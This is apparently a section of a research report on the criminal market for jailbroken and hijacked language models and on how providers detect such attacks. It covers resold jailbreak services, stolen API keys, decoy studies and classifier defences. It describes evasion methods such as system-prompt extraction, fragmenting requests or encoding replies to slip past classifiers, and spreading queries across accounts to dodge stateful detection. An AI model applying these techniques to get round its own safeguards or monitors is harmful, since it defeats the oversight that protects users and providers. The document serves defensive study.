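People also trade leaked system prompts. A system prompt is hidden text that a developer or operator puts before the user's first message to set the model's role and rules. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-language forum user who claimed to have extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Fable 5 one day after its release. A leaked prompt may help an attacker see which requests the developer expected, but it is less serious than a working jailbreak because it doesn't remove the refusals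 trained into the model or switch off a safeguard classifier.

### The first paid services

Some people pay for jailbreak services, even though others share jailbreaks for free, because they don't want to be traced. TrendAI, a security company, notes that this fear makes criminals wary of using ChatGPT directly. A paid service can also save the buyer from having to find a prompt that still works.

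Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, studied the early market partly by buying from it. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dated between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 malicious language-model services. They also found 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people publish chatbots built on existing models. Together, these make up the study's total of 212 malicious services, of which about 7 percent came from the underground market.

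The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Another seller became suspicious when they asked how well the product performed, and refused to sell to them.

At least four of the nine services ran on OpenAI's models, which made them easy to disrupt, even by accident. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three services stopped working. Two more disappeared when their websites shut down, which left four in operation by March. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have greatly overstated how many services were still available.

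DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages, while BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive service, cost $199 a month. By comparison, a conventional computer worm on an underground forum cost $399. The researchers ran 31 malicious prompts three times on each service. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did well at writing malicious code that compiled and that VirusTotal, which checks files for malware, did not flag. However, code that compiles may still not do what the buyer wants. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter, but most services did badly at building phishing websites.

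The study's best-known figure is WormGPT's revenue of $28,325, received at two of the service's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. There were 84 payments, averaging about $340 each, so probably fewer than a hundred customers paid through those addresses. The researchers paid and got nothing, and other buyers complained of the same, so the revenue is better evidence of demand than of a working product.

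### A hidden prompt over someone else's model

WormGPT's maker closed the service in 2023 after press attention, and other sellers took over the name. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two of these later products, which sellers had advertised on the criminal site BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025. Both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on request. Their operators had instructed them to keep their system prompts secret, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got them to reveal enough to show that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral.

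The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes sellers who gave an existing model hidden instructions to ignore its rules, then put their own brand on the result. It gives typical prices of €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for some private installations. It also points out that xAI could look for these prompts and cut off the accounts that send them, while Mistral has no such control over Mixtral, which is open-weight.

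The pattern held at the end of 2025. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found no home-grown criminal models running on the sellers' own machines. One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model on local hardware, but their analysis suggests that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models, such as Google's. They say this is because training a competitive model is expensive and the uncensored models that anyone can download are weaker than the commercial ones.

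Kriminal, a newer service, operates on the ordinary web and is indexed by Google. It has five plans, from free to $99 a month, with paid access starting at $12.99, and it accepts cryptocurrency. Its sellers denied on a criminal network that it was a jailbreak around another company's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* contradicts them, citing code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists xAI as the main supplier for all conversations, a second company for access to Mistral and Llama models, and a third for web search. Kriminal also offers Anthropic's Claude, though the code doesn't show how the operators access it. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) dates the research to 19 August.

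| Product | First advertised or studied | Price | Model underneath | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | 2023 | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Its source code |
| XXXGPT | 2023 | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Its page on a hosting site |
| WormGPT variant | 2024 | typically €60–100 a month | Mixtral | Its hidden prompt |
| WormGPT variant | 2025 | typically €60–100 a month | Grok | Its hidden prompt |
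| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | Probably Gemini | Outside analysis |
| Kriminal | 2026 | up to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | Its website's code |

ThreatDown considers this arrangement resilient because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. The payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what it bought. This is a good reason to think the service may go unnoticed, but a weaker reason to think it would survive discovery. If xAI closed the account behind Kriminal, most of the product would stop working until the operators opened another account or switched to another model.

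### From tutorial to product in three months

A jailbreak can become a business, as it did for a seller who calls himself Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) traces his posts on a Russian-language crime forum.

1. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a free tutorial on getting Claude Opus to write malware. He said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust. The post told readers where to buy a Claude access key for $4 from a reseller on Telegram, and which other models to try if Claude refused.
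2. Another member replied with technical details and confirmed that the methods worked.
3. On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans websites for security weaknesses. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners to help make money from it.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the first post to 31 March, but either date leaves about three months between the tutorial and the product.

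Trim spent little on the program's components. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to follow up serious weaknesses and GLM-5, a cheaper fallback from his tutorial, to write reports. It also uses fourteen conventional scanning tools, so it is hard to tell how much the jailbroken model adds. Trim also said that his instructions to Claude came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. That claim would have been a good selling point whether or not the prompt improved the results.

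Maor calls the platform commercially deployed, but the evidence is an announcement in which the seller offers free trials and asks for partners. It shows that one person could assemble and advertise such a product quickly, but not that anyone paid for it or that it found weaknesses ordinary scanners would have missed.

### How many people buy

Much of the evidence about this market comes from companies that sell protection against it and benefit when it looks large. Sellers of jailbreaks and access exaggerate too. Kriminal's home page advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if both figures are accurate, the average is about eight messages per user, which suggests that most people tried the service and left.

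Security companies also disagree about how stable the market is. Ciancaglini and Sancho see it settling around a few established sellers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes many products as short-lived, deceptive or simply renamed, although it says the demand is real. Rapid7 also sells security services and could benefit from exaggerating the threat, which makes its warnings about hype somewhat more credible.

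Academic researchers have found less interest in specialised products. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that people mostly adopted mainstream AI products and made little use of tools built for crime. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools, and valued learning from other community members. Posts are an imperfect record of what people use in private, and the study appeared before Kriminal and Trim's scanner. But the researchers had no product to sell, and they had far more data than a report on a single product.

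Lin, Li and colleagues, who counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, found similar evidence in a smaller search of three underground forums. Of the 16,106 listings they collected, 32 concerned such models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, users explained how to build one at home, which gave readers a free alternative to the paid services.

### Stolen keys and open servers

If criminals mostly want mainstream models, an ordinary account is worth more to them than a branded criminal chatbot. Programs access a commercial model with an API key, a long password that also identifies the customer to bill. Someone who steals a key can use the model for free, and the provider records the use under the victim's account. A stolen account may also expose the owner's files and past conversations. Rapid7 says free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market.

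Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so the cases don't show how common this is.

Other attackers look for models on unprotected servers. Ollama, the program that makes open-weight models easy to run, can also serve a model to other computers. If the owner leaves the server open to the internet without a password, strangers can send it requests. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. This theft of access, whether through a stolen key or an open server, is called LLMjacking.

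Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a business built on it:

1. Automated programs scan the internet for open AI servers.
2. A second group of computers tests each server to see which models it offers and how well they answer. The tests usually come two to eight hours after the scan.
3. A website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and takes cryptocurrency and PayPal.

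Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks. They set up honeypots, decoy servers that record what strangers send them, and logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They connected the testing computers to the shop through shared infrastructure. The link to the scanners rests mainly on timing, and the shop's operators may have read public lists of open servers instead. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign, so the 35,000 sessions don't measure this one business's activity.

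Many hijackers only want free computing. *LLMjacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, was set up to look like a powerful AI server. A search engine for internet-connected devices found it within three hours, and it received 113,000 requests in a month. About 23 percent of the traffic consisted of attempts to discover or exploit its AI functions. Visitors tried to use it to process technical documents and social media data, write erotic novels and pass requests on to Anthropic's models. None tried to take control of the computer itself.

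Others use the stolen model to run attacks. Zenity Labs caught three operators doing this on its decoys between March and May 2026, two of them with automated hacking programs. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the most elaborate case, which became public in October. The operators of an AI agent mistook a decoy run by the security company Symantec for a working model and sent it the agent's complete instructions. They wanted the model to find new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The instructions described about 74 tools and included a jailbreak, because a hijacked commercial model may still refuse.

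This arrangement gives the operators free use of a model through an account they don't mind losing. If the provider bans the account, the victim loses access and the operators move to another server. Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so the case shows what the operators intended but not how many real systems they broke into. The more than 127,000 requests the decoy received are also a poor measure of how many such agents exist, since most were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings.

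### What buyers of resold access get

Some people who buy unofficial access aren't criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in some countries, including China, and their prices are high for a student. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models without documenting where it comes from. The services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Of the 17, fifteen belonged to individuals who gave no clear identity, and four had closed by the time the study ended.

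The researchers tested 24 combinations of service and model across three popular services. They sent each one questions that different models tend to answer in recognisably different ways, then compared the answers with those from the official models. Eleven of the 24 failed this identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Such checks can't prove which model gave an answer, and the three services may not represent the other 14, but a gap that large means buyers were not getting the performance they paid for.

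The substitutions also affect research on jailbreaks. Harmfulness scores measured through the resellers ranged from well below the official model's to almost twice as high. A researcher who tests an attack through a reseller may report a success rate for a model that never received the prompt.

Buyers also expose whatever they send to whoever runs the server. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy server that someone had added to a pool of "free" models without the server owner's knowledge. A real user's coding agent then connected to it and sent the session history, the names of working folders and the output of commands run on the user's computer. The decoy only recorded the session, but a malicious operator could have sent back instructions for the agent to follow.

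## What attackers have been seen to use

The buyers and thieves in the last section wanted access to a model, and few of them seem to have needed a search program. Researchers have looked for real use of attack tools by reading company logs, questioning practitioners, collecting incidents and setting up decoys. The earliest evidence comes from filters against phishing, spam and malware, which criminals were trying to get past before there were chatbots to jailbreak.

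### The case against gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics and have little need for methods like projected gradient descent. Several of the researchers worked at companies that run such systems, including Meta and Norton.

They argue mainly that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that using gradients requires access to the model that outsiders rarely have. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for a defender to spot, not optimising an adversarial example. If Berlin is right, a free library such as CleverHans saves criminals only the easier part of the work.

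The model is also only one of the things an attacker has to beat. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers:

1. The first looks for signs that a program is acting instead of a person.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of normal users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The fourth inspects the content, and this is where the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack do most of their work.

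A black-box search would struggle here. The first layer is meant to stop rapid, repeated queries. The search would also have no reliable score to improve, because a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in real traffic. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the work, Apruzzese says that none of these results showed a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

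The researchers then studied a security company's phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the brands that phishers imitate. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most imitated sites, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

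All 100 phishing pages appeared to rely on simple tricks. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to ask the attackers to be certain. The sample also came from pages the detector was unsure about. A strong adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would see it.

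Their last case is a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each page. Four teams beat every detector on every page, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

| Place | Queries | What is known of the method |
|---|---:|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two specialists, who finished on the last of 42 days |
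| 2nd | 343 | |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had planned to build a surrogate model, but that takes many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The scoring encouraged this choice. A criminal with no limit on queries might prefer the fourth team's approach, which needed much less skill. The contest therefore supports the claim that attackers can do without gradients, but not the broader claim that they can do without automation.

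Academic research was poorly suited to showing what attackers use. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Sixty-three percent tested their methods on images and only 5 percent on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five ran experiments on a real system.

### What practitioners had seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). Twenty-four (17.3 percent) said yes, but the number fell when the researchers asked what had happened. Eight of the 24 said they had seen it happen more than four times.

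| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An attack on the machine learning itself | 5 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |

Of the five attacks on machine learning, two involved corrupted training data. In one, employees who feared that automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling. The other three involved misleading inputs. Two of those were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The third was a fairly clear case of an attack, in which job seekers had flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked.

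No respondent described using or facing an attack library. The closest thing to a search came up under another question, when one respondent described watching users try different comments by hand to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then share the results so that others could get past it.

The sample is small and not random. The researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members probably know more about these attacks than most practitioners do. Recruiting there should have raised the number of reported attacks, which makes the low number more convincing, although people can report only the attacks they noticed.

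### Malware and other filters since 2022

Later work on filters has added laboratory results but little evidence from real attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adapts GCG to attack a malware detector in commercial use. It accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could run a similar search by making random changes and keeping the best. Square Attack, described earlier, shows that such a search can work well on images. So even if the 2022 argument is right about gradients, defenders can't assume that attackers won't use this kind of search.

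*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see these programs' gradients or query them freely, and any changes to the traffic must leave the attack working. The most practical method is to alter the traffic without any knowledge of the model. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 finding that there is a lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, but doesn't test it again.

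Attackers can also try to fool face verification without knowing anything about the model, by holding a photograph up to the camera or feeding the app a recorded video. A fraudster has good reason to try these methods before computing an adversarial pattern.

### What the incident catalogue counts

The best-known collection of attacks on chatbots and AI agents is ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It had 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and 57 by August 2026, according to EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals.

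MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID (2024)) described new case studies as based on real attacks or on realistic red-team exercises. The 57 cases therefore include some in which the attackers were testers, although EC-Council calls them all "real-world".

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue gained 24 cases in about a year, an increase of 73 percent, but attacks did not necessarily rise by as much, because more people were looking for them and could report them more easily. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that simplified submissions and moved the catalogue to monthly releases.

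ATLAS now grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for a "realized" grade, so the grade doesn't show how often attackers use the technique. It also doesn't show what software they run.

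The catalogue is more useful for learning how attacks proceed. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) describes how the ATLAS team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous supervision. The team looked for the steps attackers depend on, since blocking one would stop several kinds of attack.

### What AI companies report

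Unlike outsiders, an AI company holds the prompts, so it could check whether an attacker had pasted a jailbreak from a forum, written one, or asked without using one. But published misuse reports have mostly been about what attackers do to other people once the model is helping them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes one such analysis from June 2026. Anthropic found that attackers no longer need to be among the most skilled to carry out every stage of a cyberattack. The most dangerous users differed from others in the techniques they asked about, not in whether they reached the model through its programming interface (API) or a coding agent. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better sign of danger than their requests.

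These findings about attacks made with AI suggest that more people have a reason to jailbreak a model, but they don't show how those people get past its refusals. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and their records don't cover what an attacker does after switching to an open-weight model.

### What decoys recorded

A decoy has no legitimate users, so researchers don't have to separate attacks from normal traffic. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that imitates Ollama, the program for running open-weight models, and left it open to the internet. It had no model behind it. A simple version gave the same answer to every prompt, while a more elaborate one could also do sums, repeat words and remember which models a visitor had installed. They ran two copies of each version, one in a commercial cloud and one on a university network, for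 84 days from 29 June 2026.

The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79 percent were only queries about which models or software version the server had. About 56,000 others were attempts to use a model, and most of these were tests too.

| What the prompt asked for | Requests |
|---|---:|
| Simple arithmetic | 31,703 |
| Repeating or reversing a word or number | 7,223 |
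| Details of the model or its instructions | 4,148 |
| A reply to a greeting | 2,988 |
| Earlier messages on the server | 138 |
| Harmful content, such as a drug recipe | 19 |

Programs clearly sent most of this traffic. On the busier of the two text interfaces, 4,205 of the 4,378 different prompts were sums to work out or strings to reverse, which a script can generate by filling a template with random values.

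The 19 harmful requests used at most nine different texts, so some visitors were repeating or copying a prompt. But 19 in 56,000 is a poor estimate of how common jailbreaks are. A visitor who asked the simple decoy for 7 times 8 got a stock reply, and may have left before trying anything else. Anyone who controls an Ollama server can also install a model that doesn't refuse, which is easier than a jailbreak.

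Of 3,832 attempts to download a model to the decoys, 501 were for abliterated models, and visitors also addressed 165 prompts to such models. This is direct evidence that people who hijack servers want models made with refusal-removal tools. It may not be many people, since all the download attempts came from 45 addresses.

Most of the attacks observed were old server attacks, now aimed at servers that run AI models. Interactsh, a conventional security program that checks whether a server can be tricked into contacting an outside address, left the clearest trace of any named tool because the addresses it generates follow a recognisable pattern. Other visitors tried to read password files, install cryptocurrency miners, or rewrite a model's instructions so that it would ask its users for bitcoin.

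Request totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all requests in the study, while the typical address sent two or three. HIVE-AI, an earlier decoy that Elzer and colleagues describe, imitated five AI services and logged 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, or about 830 a day. Each Ollama decoy averaged a similar 870 a day, but with traffic this uneven the similarity may be chance.

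The security company Zenity used a wider range of imitations, including agents and the gateways that connect companies to several models. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports that attacks began on the first day, and that some used software flaws within a day of their publication. Attackers also connected ready-made hacking agents to the hijacked models, in one case to attack a live website. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, but it fairly complains that researchers in its field are "mainly observing ourselves instead of also observing our adversaries".

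Jailbreaks appear in this kind of traffic, for example in the instructions that Symantec's decoy captured, but the real targets in that case were other people's computers.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which an AI agent looks for and exploits weaknesses in a computer system. The NCSC says Artex is getting the most attention, and also names Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

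These attacks use AI against ordinary computer systems, so the report is not evidence that anyone is running GCG or an image-attack library. It does show that criminals pick up testers' tools when those tools save them work, because the NCSC says the frameworks were "originally designed for red teaming".

The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models and illegal resellers both let attackers avoid the control that a model's developer would normally have. The quoted phrase doesn't show how many attackers had removed an open model's refusals, and some may not have needed to, because an ordinary open model may do what they ask.

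The size of the rise is uncertain. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two statements can both be true, since AI-assisted attacks could grow quickly from a low base or replace manual attacks. The frameworks are also noisy, so a rise in detected attacks may partly reflect a switch to tools that are easier to detect.

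### What leaves no trace

All this evidence over-represents attacks that failed or that nobody tried to hide. If 100 phishers used a gradient method and the detector confidently passed 95 of their pages, analysts would see only the other five and conclude that the method is rare and doesn't work very well. A successful jailbreak can also look like an ordinary conversation, and one run on a private copy of a model leaves no record that others can see.

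Decoys miss the more careful attackers, who can list the signs of a decoy in their AI agent's instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source decoys in 97 percent of cases when given such a list, and in 19 percent without it.

Even a captured prompt may not reveal whether a program wrote it. A GCG string looks like gibberish, so an analyst would at least suspect a program. But PAIR and trained attacker models produce ordinary language that a person could have written. Their absence from the record is therefore weaker evidence that attackers don't use them than the absence of gibberish strings is for GCG.

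### Which claims about a changed threat hold up

Attackers now look for AI models to steal, and this is the best-supported change in their behavior. Independent groups using different decoys all recorded it, and the finding doesn't rely on guesses about the visitors' intent. There is also good evidence that attackers have adopted AI hacking agents built for testers. According to the NCSC, these make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability.

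The claim that attacks on AI models themselves are rising is much weaker. Nobody ran the 2026 decoys in earlier years, so there is no baseline, and the growth of ATLAS partly reflects better reporting. There is no good field evidence that criminals use adversarial-example libraries or gradient searches against chatbots, and they have little need to, because uncensored models are free to download.

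The economic argument of 2022 may not last, because it depended on the engineering being expensive. Coding agents like those in *Claudini* can now write and improve attack programs for the price of a subscription, so an attacker could have an agent build the varied, unmarked attacks that Berlin described. The decoys and reports above contain no confirmed case of this.

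## Detecting attacks made with tools

A company that hosts a model sees every request, including the failed attempts that outside researchers miss. It can check requests individually, compare them with one another, or study the account that sent them.

### Text that looks wrong

GCG's strings look like gibberish, and a program can measure that. Perplexity turns the probabilities that a language model gives to a text's tokens into one number for how surprising the text is:

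perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each one. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. An odd-text filter blocks messages whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

A perplexity filter can miss a short attack string in a long message. If an attacker adds 20 tokens of high-perplexity text to 200 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 19. The filter therefore has to measure short stretches separately, such as 20 tokens at a time, so that the string stands out.

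Harmless messages can also contain odd text, such as computer code, part numbers and languages that the filter's model predicts poorly. A threshold low enough to catch every attack string would block some of these messages. An attacker can also add perplexity to the loss so that the search favours more natural-sounding strings, although this leaves fewer to choose from. The filter doesn't stop PAIR, Crescendo or trained attacker models, because their prompts are ordinary prose.

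### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A safeguard classifier classifies messages by their meaning. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply without access to the prompt. This version increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

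*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past that design. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking fragments and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in coded language that looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Both methods make the model less useful. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack that combined them and to 49 percent under another.

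Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question while the model is still writing. This took 50 percent more compute to run, so the team added a first check that uses less. In the final version, this first check is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal activity by learned weights and adds up the results, much like the toy cat-and-dog classifier described earlier. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

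The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores. Anthropic paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about such weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

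| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and well supported, but the security gain is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The new design also doesn't account for most of the fall in refusals since the first version, because the rebuilt old design already refused only 0.073 percent.

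No paid tester found a jailbreak that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

OpenAI's monitor also has two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a reasoning model then checks whether the reply breaks the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases in a deliberately difficult test and 80.6 percent of the hacking cases. The second stage resembles GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the open-weight classifier that *Claudini*'s agents learned to fool. If strings that fool the open model also fool the private one, an attacker could use the open model as a surrogate.

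### What stricter classifiers cost users

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5.

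SecureBio, an outside group, measured a similar trade-off for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the protected model refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1 to 4.7 percent. Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.05 percent isn't directly comparable because it covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A biologist who uses a protected model every day will be refused much more often than the overall rate suggests.

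### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests.

- Of the 100 attacks, it flags 95.
- Of the 999,900 other requests, it flags about 1,000.
- Only about 9 percent of its alarms are real.

Catching more attacks barely changes this. A detector that caught all 100 would still raise ten false alarms for every real one. How the service can respond to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. Refusing 1,000 harmless requests in a million may be acceptable, but closing an account after every alarm would mostly punish innocent people.

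A second check examines only the 1,095 flagged requests, so it can be slower and more expensive. If it confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, about 86 real and 50 false alarms remain. This means 63 percent of the remaining alarms are real, but the system misses 14 attacks instead of five.

The first check can also be much looser if a second one follows. Suppose the first catches 99 percent of attacks and flags 5 percent of harmless requests, so that about 50,000 requests go to the second check. If the second has the original detector's error rates, it would leave 94 real alarms and 50 false ones. Anthropic combines its probe and classifier in roughly this way.

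The figure of 50 assumes that the mistakes are unrelated. As with two judges, some mistakes would overlap, so the real number would be higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked well. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, not harmless requests.

### Comparing requests with one another

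A search is easier to catch than a single attack because it needs many attempts. PAIR sends up to 90 prompts for one goal. If the detector above caught 95 percent of them, an attack that used all 90 would set off about 86 alarms. Only about one in 9,000 ordinary accounts that sent 90 requests would set off three or more by chance. The share of such accounts would be higher in practice because false alarms cluster in the accounts of people such as toxicologists and security researchers.

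Stateful detection can also find attempts that look harmless individually. Typically, the service stores a compact summary of each recent request, compares every new request with the stored ones, and raises an alarm if too many are nearly the same. GCG would be easy to spot this way, because any two of the 20-token strings it tests within one step share at least 18 tokens.

But harmless users also send near-duplicates. A company might run the same instructions on 10,000 invoices, and a developer might repeat a test after every change to an application. Near-duplicates alone are therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the detector needs another sign, such as repeated refusals.

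Published research has found that attackers who know about stateful detection can adapt their queries to avoid it. They can also split the search among many accounts, so that 1,000 accounts would each send 256 of GCG's 256,000 queries. Some attacks need few queries. Square Attack, for example, often fooled an image classifier in 11 or fewer. PAIR rewrites its prompt on each attempt, so to detect it the service would have to compare the meanings of prompts instead of their words, but then an honest user who rephrases a question three times would look similar to an attacker.

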